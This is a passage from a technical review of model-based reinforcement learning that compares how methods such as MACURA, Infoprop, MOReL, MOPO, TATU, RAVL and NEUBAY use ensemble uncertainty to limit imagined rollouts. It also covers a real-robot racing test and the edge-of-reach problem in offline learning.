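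A large ξ lets in unreliable predictions, and learning becomes unstable as the policy exploits them. A small ξ also made learning unstable, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to overfitting, because a strict threshold leaves only a narrow set of imagined states close to the existing data, and the critic trains repeatedly on similar transitions. They did not test this explanation separately, but if it is right, minimising uncertainty is the wrong goal, because the agent also needs varied data.

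The researchers recommend starting with ξ = 1. If learning becomes unstable near the end of training, the model's uncertainty on its own data may have fallen so far that κ is too low, and the designer should raise ξ. If learning is unstable from the start, the model is probably inaccurate even near its training data, and the designer should lower ξ. This early instability occurred on Walker2d, where MBPO's learning was also fragile with one-step rollouts. The advice is practical in a simulator, but the designer needs at least one training run to know which way to adjust ξ. On a real robot, each run would use up some of the experience the model is supposed to save.

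Adaptive rollouts also did not keep MACURA stable indefinitely. The researchers extended training on half-cheetah from 400,000 to 1 million real steps and found that both MACURA and MBPO became unstable. They suspect that the model or the critic overfitted after training on similar data for so long.

The 10-step cap also matters. Frauenknecht and colleagues raised it to 100 steps on Hopper in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. MACURA's rollouts were more consistent than MBPO's, especially in the early steps, but neither method produced consistent data over long horizons. The paper attributes MACURA's failure to trajectory sampling and to a stopping rule that checks each step separately. A rollout can pass that test at every step while its total error keeps growing, so the paper's own method, Infoprop, adds up the uncertainty along the rollout.

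## Infoprop: adding up the uncertainty along a rollout

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht et al.) introduces Infoprop, which ends a rollout when its accumulated uncertainty gets too large. If every step has a disagreement of 4, for example, a one-step threshold of 10 would never end the rollout, but a limit on the total eventually would. Infoprop also changes how the agent draws each imagined state, to remove the extra randomness that trajectory sampling adds.

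### The extra randomness in trajectory sampling

A learner trained on these rollouts cannot distinguish the predicted noise from the variation caused by switching between ensemble members, so it treats both as randomness in the environment.

Suppose the environment adds noise with variance 1 at every step, and the members' means have a variance of 0.25. An imagined step then has a variance of 1.25. If deviations add up as in a random walk, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 11.2, compared with 10 from the environment's noise alone. If the variance of the members' means is 3, it is 20.

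Frauenknecht and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a random walk with one state variable. They simulated 1,000 walks of 100 steps, trained an ensemble of five networks with two hidden neurons each on them, and generated 1,000 imagined walks with each method. The walks from trajectory sampling soon spread out far more than the real ones, while those from Infoprop spread out only slightly more.

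### How Infoprop draws the next state

Infoprop treats the members' predictions as noisy measurements of the same thing and combines them with methods that engineers use for sensor readings. For a single state variable, each step works as follows:

1. Combine the members' predictions into one Gaussian, which estimates the environment's own distribution. Its variance v is 1 divided by the average of the members' 1/σ². Its mean m is the average of their means, weighted by 1/σ².
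2. Compute the disagreement variance d, the average squared distance between the members' means and m.
3. Draw a sample ŝ by trajectory sampling. It contains both environment noise and model error.
4. Infer the real next state that ŝ corresponds to. The answer is a Gaussian with mean m + K(ŝ − m) and variance (1 − K)v, where K = v/(v + d) is called the gain.
5. Draw the next state of the rollout from this Gaussian.

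In the example above, v is 1 and d is 0.25, so the gain is 0.8. The agent treats 80% of the sample's distance from m as real noise and the rest as model error. If m is 0 and the sample is 1.5, the inferred state has a mean of 1.2 and a remaining variance of 0.2. Over many samples, the inferred means have a variance of 0.8, and adding the remaining 0.2 gives 1, the same as the environment's variance.

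In step 1, Frauenknecht and colleagues combine the ensemble members' predictions using covariance intersection, a cautious rule for estimates whose errors may be related in unknown ways. They need such a rule because the members learn from much the same data. For five predictions, each with a variance of 1, it gives a combined variance of 1, whereas the usual rule for independent sensors would give 0.2. The cautious rule also suits the purpose, since training more networks does not make the environment less random.

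The agent can use the remaining variance in step 4 to judge how far to trust the states it samples. Drawing states directly from the Gaussian in step 1 would be simpler and give the same spread, but *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* explains that it would not provide this information.

### From remaining variance to a running total

Infoprop converts the remaining variance into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For one state variable, the entropy is

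H = ½ log₂(2πe × remaining variance) − log₂(Δ)

Here Δ is the width of the bins used to divide up the variable's values. Doubling the remaining standard deviation adds one bit. With v = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the entropy rises with disagreement as follows:

| Disagreement variance d | Gain K | Remaining variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 5.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
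| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

If the ensemble members agree perfectly, the sample identifies the real next state exactly, and no variance remains. The more they disagree, the less information the sample carries about that state.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the sum of these entropies measures the uncertainty about the whole real trajectory, given the imagined one. They compare a rollout to a message sent through a noisy channel, where the environment's behaviour is the signal, the ensemble's disagreement is the noise, and the sum is the information lost.

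Each entropy in this sum describes the uncertainty added at one step, starting from the current imagined state, so the sum doesn't measure how far the imagined robot has drifted from the real one. Suppose the model makes an error of 0.1. After 20 more steps, the error shrinks to 0.012 in a stable system that multiplies deviations by 0.9 at each step, but grows to 0.67 in an unstable one that multiplies them by 1.1. The original error adds the same amount to the sum in both cases. Infoprop can react to the growth only if the rollout reaches states where the ensemble members disagree more.

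### Two stopping rules and three constants

A rollout ends when either of two things happens:

- **The model is too uncertain at one step.** The threshold λ₁ is the 99% quantile of the one-step entropies on the agent's stored real data.
- **Too much uncertainty has accumulated.** The threshold λ₂ for the total is ξ times the 1% quantile of the same entropies, with ξ = 100.

The agent computes both thresholds separately for each state variable and ends the rollout as soon as any variable exceeds either one. It recomputes them each time it retrains the model, which is every 250 real steps in the experiments.

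Suppose the 1% quantile is 2 bits, so the total may reach 200 bits. A rollout at 2 bits per step lasts 100 steps, and one at 10 bits per step lasts 20. The extra 8 bits per step mean that the remaining standard deviation is 256 times larger, but the total grows only five times as fast.

The total also depends on the bin width Δ. Making the bins 16 times narrower adds 4 bits to every entropy. In the example, the quantile becomes 6 bits and the second rollout's entropy becomes 14 bits per step, so the same rollout from the same model lasts about 42 steps instead of 20. The bin width doesn't affect the one-step rule, because changing it shifts the entropy and the threshold by the same amount.

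A better model doesn't always get longer rollouts, either. If training halved every standard deviation on both real and imagined data, each entropy would fall by one bit. The quantile would then be 1 bit and the second rollout's entropy 9 bits, so that rollout would last only 11 steps. Rollouts get longer only if the model's uncertainty on imagined states moves closer to its uncertainty on real ones.

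The one-step rule can also end rollouts that stay near the training data. If each step had an independent 1% chance of exceeding λ₁, a rollout would last about 100 steps on average. With 11 independent state variables, each with its own threshold, it would last only about 10. Real state variables and successive steps aren't independent, but the example shows that the effect of the 99% quantile depends on the number of variables in the robot's state.

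Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same three constants (0.99, 0.01 and 100) in all their main experiments without tuning them. This is an improvement on MACURA, whose scale factor needs tuning for each task. But they still chose the constants by hand, and they used different learning rates and other training settings for the dynamics model on each task, which can change how much the ensemble's members disagree.

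### What Infoprop assumes inside the certain region

Infoprop relies on two assumptions about the model in its certain region, which is the set of states and actions that pass the one-step rule. The model's bias must be negligible, and its predicted variance must be at least as large as the environment's real noise. Frauenknecht and colleagues support both assumptions with the random walk, where Infoprop showed no substantial bias and slightly too much spread, and they report similar behaviour on more complex tasks.

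Like STEVE, Infoprop cannot detect an error that all members share. If all five means are too high by 0.2, the disagreement is 0, so Infoprop would treat the model as perfect and let the rollout continue. In a random walk, the error would grow to 20 after 100 steps. The certain region cannot prevent this, because the agent defines it using the same disagreement.

If the ensemble members underestimate the variance, the remaining variance can be small even when they disagree strongly. It equals vd/(v + d), which never exceeds v. Suppose every member predicts a variance of v = 0.01, but their means have a variance of d = 9. The remaining variance is about 0.01. It would be about the same if v were 1 and d were 0.01, even though the members would then nearly agree. MACURA's pairwise measure would be above 200 in the first case and about 0.003 in the second. Infoprop therefore depends on the predicted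 variances to recognise unfamiliar states, but Chua and colleagues warned that these variances are unreliable in such states.

The benchmark tasks use a deterministic simulator, where no predicted variance can be too small, so they cannot test whether a model underestimates noise. They can show the problem when a model overestimates it, because Infoprop keeps the predicted variance in its rollouts even when the environment has no noise.

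Both kinds of problem can occur in practice. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published world model of a four-legged robot whose five predictors share part of one network. Their disagreement ranked errors well but understated their size, even at one step. We would expect this if the predictors shared some of their mistakes. Over 100-step forecasts, only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. The model's software feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions instead, the share rose to 33%.

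The predicted variance in that model also collapsed towards zero. Its training loss is the squared error of a random draw from the prediction. This loss averages (μ − s′)² + σ², so it is lowest when σ is 0. The loss that Chua and colleagues used does not have this flaw. Singh tested only one robot and one dataset, so these results are a reason to check Infoprop's assumptions on each new model, but they don't show that Infoprop's own ensembles violate them.

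The assumptions matter even more when the rollouts serve as a safety check. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter on Infoprop rollouts. They note that the filter's safety carries over to the real environment only if the model is accurate throughout the region classed as certain.

### Data quality on Hopper

Frauenknecht and colleagues put Infoprop into MBPO's training loop and called the result Infoprop-Dyna. The agent starts 100,000 rollouts after every 250 real steps, or 400 per real step, the same rate as MBPO. Like MACURA, it uses pink noise to explore.

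One Infoprop experiment compared ways of generating rollouts from the stored states of an agent trained on Hopper for 120,000 real steps. It focused on the angular velocity of the robot's foot joint. With the stopping rules switched off, Infoprop's rollouts stayed much closer to the real distribution over 20 steps than trajectory sampling's did, so Infoprop's way of drawing states helped on its own.

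The researchers then compared the complete methods. MBPO's rollouts ran for 11 steps and spread widely. MACURA's stopped after at most 10 steps and stayed closer to the real data. Infoprop's ran for up to 100 steps and remained consistent, because the stopping rules ended rollouts that had become distorted.

They also compared the real and imagined data that each agent had stored during training. For the same joint, MBPO and MACURA had severe outliers in their imagined data, while Infoprop-Dyna's imagined data closely followed its real data despite the longer rollouts. The one-step rule causes part of this similarity by rejecting predictions that are unusually uncertain compared with those for the stored data. The similarity doesn't show that the imagined data cover the new situations that an improved policy would reach.

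### Rollout lengths and returns

The main experiments covered four tasks, with five runs each, and Humanoid was tested separately. Infoprop-Dyna's returns matched or exceeded MACURA's on all four tasks. It also learned faster than MBPO and reached higher final returns, and it outperformed SAC with a fraction of the real data. The results for the other three methods came from the earlier MACURA experiments.

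| Task | Average rollout length | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, Walker2d, Hopper | Much longer than with MBPO or MACURA | At least as good as MACURA's |
| Ant | Not much longer, and fell during training | At least as good as MACURA's |
| Humanoid | Fell when the policy changed abruptly | Rose more slowly than MACURA's, then became unstable |

These results show that an agent can get good returns with long rollouts, which MBPO did not do on Hopper at 200 steps. The extra length may not have caused the improvement over MBPO, because Infoprop-Dyna also draws states differently, explores with pink noise and uses its own training settings. A version of Infoprop with a 10-step cap would have helped to separate these effects.

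Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the shrinking rollouts on Ant to primacy bias, in which a model overfits the first data it receives and later struggles to generalise. The members of an overfitted ensemble would agree closely on stored data, which would lower both thresholds, but still disagree about new states, so rollouts that entered those states would end early. If this explanation is right, the stopping rules worked as intended on Ant, and rollouts became short because the model had stopped improving on new states.

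### Good data and an unstable learner

Infoprop's performance on Humanoid became unstable towards the end of training. The drops coincided with peaks in the critic's loss, and Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the critic had overfitted and lost some of its ability to learn. They had limited the agent to 10 updates per real step, which they say explains why it learned more slowly than MACURA. With more updates, the instability began earlier.

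The imagined data do not seem to have caused the problem, since they remained consistent with the real data, at least for the plotted state variable. When high critic losses changed the policy, the average rollout length fell, as it should when a policy moves into less familiar states, but shorter rollouts could not repair the critic.

The researchers investigated further on Hopper by changing the quantile for the one-step rule:

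| Quantile for λ₁ | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Unstable throughout training | Stable |
| 0.99 (used in the main experiments) | Less stable than 0.9999 | Not needed for the main results |
| 0.9999 | Most stable of the three | Not needed for the main results |

The strictest setting gave the most accurate data but the worst learning. MACURA showed the same pattern when its scale factor was small. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside each layer of a network. Adding it to the policy and the critic made learning stable even at 0.97. The researchers did not report the same test on Humanoid, so their explanation of the failure there remains a hypothesis.

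The best threshold therefore depended on the learner as well as the model. Under the same measure of model uncertainty, a strict threshold that was harmful with one critic became usable with another. Frauenknecht and colleagues also point out that long rollouts can rapidly change the mix of imagined data, especially early in training, and that critics struggle to learn from data that keep changing. Neither stopping rule accounts for this.

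### Racing the Mini Wheelbot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested Infoprop-Dyna on a real robot, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that has to balance while it drives. It cannot control its heading directly, so it turns through gyroscopic effects and its wheel's contact with the ground. In *The Mini Wheelbot*, Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe (2025) describe the robot as unstable and note that classic linear methods cannot control its heading.

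The task was to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible. The agent observed the robot's estimated state and the positions of the next 30 points on the track, and set the motor torques directly. Its reward increased with speed along the track and decreased with distance from the centreline, and it received a penalty for crashing or leaving the track.

The dynamics model predicted only the robot's own motion, since the software could compute the view of the track from the track's known layout. The robot estimates its state from onboard sensors, and a single reading does not contain everything that affects its next movement. The researchers therefore gave the model a short history of states and motor commands.

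Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot by joystick, while an approximate model predictive controller (AMPC), a fast approximation of a controller that plans ahead, controlled the motors. The robot then collected data with its current policy and sent them to a computing cluster, which retrained the model, improved the policy on imagined rollouts and sent the updated policy back. Training used no physics simulator. Running many rollouts in parallel kept the training time comparable to the time spent collecting data.

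The agent learned to take corners within the first five minutes of real experience and completed its first lap after six. By seven to eight minutes it could drive several laps, though it still wobbled in tight turns. It reached its best performance after 11 minutes:

| Controller | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| AMPC | 0.15 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Infoprop-Dyna after 11 minutes | 0.50 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

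The trained agent completed more than three times as many laps as the AMPC and stayed closer to the centreline. It took fast corners with controlled wheel slip, which is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator. Here, learning a model from the robot's own data had a clear advantage over building one by hand.

The AMPC was a modest baseline, because nobody had designed a controller for this racing task before. Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run on one track, and they did not compare Infoprop with MBPO, MACURA or a fixed rollout length on the robot. The experiment shows that the complete system can learn a difficult task from very little real data, but not how much adding up the uncertainty along each rollout contributed.

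## Offline methods: limiting rollouts when no new data can be collected

Infoprop and the online methods before it collect real data while they learn. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot earns a high reward by diving forwards, the robot tries the dive and falls, and the next round of model training includes the fall. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, perhaps produced by a human operator or an older controller. It never tries the dive, so no new data corrects the model, and the policy can keep exploiting the mistake until training ends.

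Tuning is also harder offline. Frauenknecht and colleagues advise adjusting MACURA's scale factor after watching a training run, but an offline designer cannot see how well a policy works without running it in the real environment. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the final policies in the true environment, and they describe this as common practice. Such testing isn't possible on a real offline problem, so a limit on rollouts that needs no tuning would be especially useful here.

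Most offline methods use MBPO's training loop without taking steps in the real environment, so every rollout starts from a state in the dataset. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this loop alone on a Walker2d dataset. The returns were poor, while the critic's value estimates grew exponentially. MOReL, MOPO and TATU each add a rule to prevent such failures.

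### MOReL: a halt state with a penalty

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced MOReL in *MOReL* (2020). They measure disagreement as the largest distance between the next states that any two ensemble members predict:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

A single outlying prediction is enough to raise this score. If four members predict a position of 1.0 and a fifth predicts 2.0, the score is 1.0, while the standard deviation of the five predictions is only 0.4. The researchers compute the score for every state and action in the dataset to measure how much the members disagree on familiar data. During a rollout, any score above a threshold ends the rollout with a large negative reward.

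*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses this rule as a change to the dynamics model. Every state-action pair that the agent classes as unknown always leads to a state called HALT, which has a very low reward and which the agent can never leave. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown, whereas MOPO subtracts a varying amount from the reward.

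Like MOReL, MACURA ends a rollout at a threshold, but it discards the uncertain transition, so the critic must estimate the value of the last state. MOReL instead gives a definite penalty for entering an unknown state, which the policy can learn to avoid in advance. Ni and colleagues argue that MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps, even when compounding error is severe, because the critic never has to estimate the value of an unknown state.

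The rule also stops the agent from discovering anything good outside its data. If the dataset contains only mediocre behaviour, the actions that would improve on it may all lead to HALT.

### MOPO: short rollouts and a penalty on predicted noise

Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced MOPO in *MOPO: Model-Based Offline Policy Optimization* (2020). Its rollouts have a fixed length, typically between 1 and 5 steps according to Ni and colleagues, and the agent reduces every imagined reward:

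penalised reward = r̂ − λ maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

Here σᵢ contains the standard deviations that ensemble member i predicts for the next state and reward, so the score is the largest noise that any member predicts. It does not include the distances between the members' means, so it does not measure ensemble disagreement. Ni and colleagues describe it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call it a disagreement penalty, a label that fits MOReL better than MOPO.

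The two kinds of score can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose the five means are 0.2, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9, and every member predicts a standard deviation of 0.05. The means have a standard deviation of about 0.6, but MOPO's score is only 0.05. If all five members instead predict a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the means is 0, but MOPO's score is 1. Taking the maximum may help somewhat on unfamiliar inputs, where some members are likely to predict more noise than others. But Chua and colleagues had already warned that these predicted variances are unreliable far from the training data.

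Zymla and colleagues tested a penalty based on ensemble disagreement. They trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot on imagined rollouts of up to 160 steps, with several values of λ. Without the penalty, the policy earned a higher reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. As λ increased, the difference between imagined and simulated returns shrank, and so did the imagined reward. The penalty therefore reduced model exploitation but made the policy somewhat worse at the task.

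### TATU: a limit on the total

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced TATU in *Uncertainty-Driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. TATU adds up the uncertainty along a rollout and ends the rollout when the total passes a threshold. According to Ni and colleagues, the threshold is half the largest uncertainty in the dataset, and rollouts have at most 5 steps. Infoprop later also used a running total, but of entropies.

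If the largest uncertainty in the dataset is 10, the limit on a rollout's total uncertainty is 5. A rollout with an uncertainty of 0.8 at each step can run for all 5 steps, while one with an uncertainty of 2 at each step passes the limit at step 3. A rollout can reach the maximum length only if its average uncertainty is at most a tenth of the dataset's largest value. A single step can end the rollout even if its state and action are in the dataset.

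This threshold adjusts to the scale of the ensemble's uncertainty, but the designer still chooses the fraction and the maximum length. Rollouts of only 5 steps also leave little time for a running total to catch slowly accumulating error that a one-step threshold would miss.

### Choosing the length and the penalty together

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared the uncertainty scores that different methods use and studied how they interact with the number of models and the rollout length. They then used Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search method, to choose these settings. The resulting combinations were very different from the hand-tuned ones in earlier work and performed much better. Comparing two scores at one fixed rollout length can therefore be misleading.

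The best rollout length can depend on the penalty. ADM-v2, a 2026 method discussed by Ni and colleagues, penalises uncertainty and runs rollouts for a full episode of up to 1,000 steps. Long rollouts helped it most when the penalty was strong. With a light penalty, very long rollouts could make performance worse, presumably because the policy had more opportunity to exploit the model. A designer who changes λ may therefore need to search for the best k again.

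### A perfect model makes short rollouts fail

Rollouts are usually kept short because of model error, so a better model should give better results. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator and leaving everything else unchanged, including the short rollouts. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO and similar methods become zero and the methods reduce to the same algorithm, which means one set of runs can represent them all. The table compares those runs with the published results of MOBILE, a 2023 method with a disagreement-based penalty, and with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

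| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty method, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
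| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, performance mostly collapsed even with perfect predictions, so model error cannot be the cause. Sims and colleagues attribute the failure to "edge-of-reach" states, which the agent can reach at the last step of a rollout but not at any earlier step, whatever policy it follows.

Suppose a robot can move up to 1 metre per step along a line, the dataset covers positions from 0 to 10 metres, and rollouts have three steps. Starting from 10 metres, the robot can reach 12 metres in two steps and then try another action from there. It can reach 13 metres only at the third step, when the rollout ends. The training data can therefore include 13 metres as the result of an action, but never an action taken from there.

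The critic's target for the move from 12 to 13 metres includes its own estimate of the value of 13, and no transition starts from 13 to correct that estimate. The policy avoids 13 metres if the estimate is too low, but if it is too high, the policy moves towards 13 and the critic's updates spread the error back to 12 metres, then 11, and so on.

The error can also grow with each update. Neural networks generalise between nearby inputs, so raising the value at 12 metres tends to raise it at 13. Suppose the network always puts the value at 13 metres 5% above the value at 12. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards, each round of updates multiplies both values by about 1.04, and after 100 rounds they are about 48 times as high. An online agent following this policy would eventually walk to 13 metres, discover the true rewards there and start later rollouts from that position, but an offline agent can't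 collect this new data.

### Evidence for the edge-of-reach explanation

Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional environment where each action just moves the agent. They used the true dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved at first, but the policy then began to aim at states and actions it had not observed. After about 160 epochs, it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. By the end, it headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

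The researchers then supplied the correct values at the edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else. This correction affected only 0.4% of the states in training but solved the problem completely. The experiment is the best evidence for their explanation because it removes the proposed cause while keeping the rollouts short.

They also checked for model exploitation in the standard benchmark with a learned model. Model exploitation could explain the exploding value estimates on Walker2d only if the model predicted rewards of around 100 million, but its predicted rewards were below 10 and no higher than the true ones.

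Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the dataset, where model uncertainty tends to be higher, so penalizing uncertainty also keeps the policy away from them. Sims and colleagues detect these states by the spread of an ensemble of value functions, and the penalties correlated with that spread. A penalty that improves returns may therefore be correcting a fault in the critic's training rather than the model error it was designed to address.

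The conclusion doesn't apply equally to every method. Sims and colleagues list MOReL among the methods that fail with a perfect model, but short rollouts cause this failure, and MOReL's rollouts can be hundreds of steps long. On the half-cheetah medium dataset, the perfect model made little difference. The researchers also acknowledge that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

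An uncertainty threshold doesn't automatically avoid the problem either. When MACURA discards an uncertain transition, the state just before it may remain in the data only as the result of an earlier action. If this happens every time a rollout reaches that state, the critic never learns its value. Such states then occur at the boundary of the region where the model is certain, instead of after a fixed number of steps. MOReL avoids this by giving everything beyond the boundary a fixed low value.

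### RAVL: caution about values

RAVL ("reach-aware value learning") leaves the rollouts alone and changes the critic. It trains an ensemble of N value functions, and each one learns from the lowest estimate that any of them gives for the next state:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qⁱ(s′, π(s′))

At a state the critic has trained on, the estimates should be close together, so taking the lowest has little effect. If they are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the target uses 98 instead of the average, 100. At an edge-of-reach state, the estimates might be 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180. The target would then use 20, which gives the policy little reason to go there. In the simple environment, the value functions did disagree much more about edge-of-reach states than about others.

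When Sims and colleagues tested RAVL with a perfect model on nine datasets, it scored between 76 and 109 on all of them. With a learned model, it largely matched the best existing methods without penalizing model uncertainty, although it did worse than MOBILE on the Hopper medium dataset. Because it also needed fewer epochs on most datasets, its total running time was about 70% shorter than MOBILE's.

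RAVL doesn't choose a rollout length, and it doesn't protect against a model that confidently predicts rewards that do not exist. Sims and colleagues suggest combining it with an uncertainty penalty where model error is serious. The designer would then have separate signals for uncertainty in the critic and in the model.

### NEUBAY: long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues address the same overestimation by making rollouts much longer, so that the value of the last state has little weight. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each member of an ensemble of 100 networks as a possible version of the environment. Each rollout uses one randomly drawn member throughout, as in the TS∞ variant of PETS. The policy depends on what has happened so far in the episode, so the agent can learn to recognise which version it is in and adapt. The agent maximises its average return over these versions and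 doesn't assume the worst about unfamiliar actions.

The stopping rule uses the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions:

1. Compute this disagreement for every state and action in the dataset.
2. Set the threshold to a chosen quantile, ζ, of these values.
3. End a rollout when an imagined state and action exceed the threshold, when the task ends, or when the episode reaches its time limit.

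Rollouts have no other maximum length. In the main experiments, ζ is 1, so the threshold is the largest disagreement anywhere in the dataset, and the agent relies on the model wherever disagreement is no higher than that. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest rollouts had between 256 and 1,000 steps.

Ni and colleagues then tried stricter thresholds. The table shows average scores on four groups of datasets, leaving out a few on which the method scored zero:

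| Quantile ζ | D4RL locomotion (12) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | Robot hand (3) | Ant in a maze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

With ζ = 0.9, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, where the value estimates were far higher than the returns the policies earned. If each step had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, the average rollout would have about 10 steps, so the critic's value estimate for the rollout's last state would keep about 90% of its weight.

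The comparison somewhat favours the loosest threshold, because the researchers had tuned the learning rate and the share of real data with ζ = 1. But the decline is large and appears in every group, so tuning is unlikely to be the only cause. Strict thresholds also made MACURA and Infoprop unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspected overfitting, but their experiments did not rule out another possible cause, poorly estimated values at the ends of rollouts.

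### What made NEUBAY's long rollouts possible

A loose threshold would be dangerous with a model whose errors can grow exponentially. NEUBAY's dynamics model includes layer normalisation, which limits how far a prediction can move from the current state in one step, so the imagined state's distance from where it started grows at most linearly with the number of steps. This limit keeps predictions from becoming absurdly large, but it doesn't make them correct. In a test on half-cheetah, predictions without layer normalisation diverged after about 10 steps.

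Shrinking the ensemble also lowered the average score on the D4RL locomotion datasets, from 80.1 with 100 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. Smaller ensembles may represent fewer possible environments and estimate disagreement less reliably, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

A small penalty on disagreement made little difference to the average score. On the same datasets, a coefficient of 0.2 gave an average of 80.4, while a coefficient of 5 gave 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On the Hopper medium dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but on the maze tasks, every penalty tested lowered the average from 43.2 to 12 or less.

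NEUBAY was competitive with methods that penalise uncertainty, but not better on average. It scored 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 83.6 for the best alternative, and 64.7 on NeoRL, compared with 73.3. It had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them. It did best where the dataset contained poor behaviour or covered a moderate range of situations. Where the data were better but covered a narrow range, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets.

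These results show that an uncertainty threshold can replace a hand-set maximum length, at least with this model and learner. The same value of ζ worked across all the main experiments, although the designer still had to tune other settings. But the threshold depends on the largest disagreement in the dataset, so one unusual recording could make it much looser.

### PLATO: weighting short rollouts

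Jeong and colleagues keep rollouts short and use disagreement to set how much the policy learns from each step. Their method, PLATO, trains on datasets from many related tasks, such as walking with different amounts of friction, to prepare the agent for tasks outside that range. A network summarises each task as a list of numbers. PLATO shifts these numbers away from the average of the training tasks to represent a more extreme task, and an ensemble of ten models predicts what would happen in that task.

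Each rollout has between 2 and 5 steps, a length the designer sets for each environment. A step with disagreement u gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + λu)

If λ is 5, a disagreement of 0.2 halves the step's influence. The agent uses these steps to train only its policy, and the critic trains only on real transitions. Imagined final states therefore never enter the critic's training targets and can't cause the edge-of-reach problem the way Sims and colleagues describe. But the policy still relies on the critic's value estimates for imagined tasks that the critic has never trained on.

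On tasks outside the training range, PLATO had the highest average return in all eight sets of simulated tasks. Its lead ranged from very small (369 compared with 366 on Hopper with altered friction) to large (649 compared with 454 on a walker with altered friction). Removing the weights lowered returns in all six environments where the researchers tried it, as did training the critic on imagined data. The weights therefore helped even over a few steps, but the experiments did not test whether disagreement could also be used to set the rollout length.

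### Truncating rollouts while training the model

These methods train the model first and then limit the rollouts that train the policy. Zymla and colleagues instead apply their disagreement threshold while training the model itself, so that rollouts start short and lengthen as the model improves. Long rollouts from a poor early model waste computation and can give misleading feedback.

The table gives results for ANYmal-D, a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over three runs. A model that always predicted the average state would have an error of about 1. For the two methods that use less compute, the table gives the number of steps they needed to match the 32-step accuracy of training with constant 32-step rollouts.

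| Training rollouts | Rollout steps | Final error over 32 steps | Final error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant length of 32 | 3,250 | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Constant length of 8 | 1,090 | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Adaptive, 4 to 32 | 924 | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The adaptive method reduced total arithmetic by 70%, slightly less than the reduction in rollout steps, because the model also has to process 32 steps of past data before each rollout. In one long forecast, the model trained on 8-step rollouts predicted an impossible-looking pose after 96 steps, while the adaptive model's joint angles were still within about 0.08 radians of the true values after 160 steps.

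Zymla and colleagues also tested whether training required the uncertainty signal at every step. They recorded the rollout lengths from each adaptive run, then trained a new model with the same sequence of lengths and no threshold. Any differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance at every forecast length. The benefit therefore came from the order of short and long rollouts, not from stopping at the moments when the model was uncertain.

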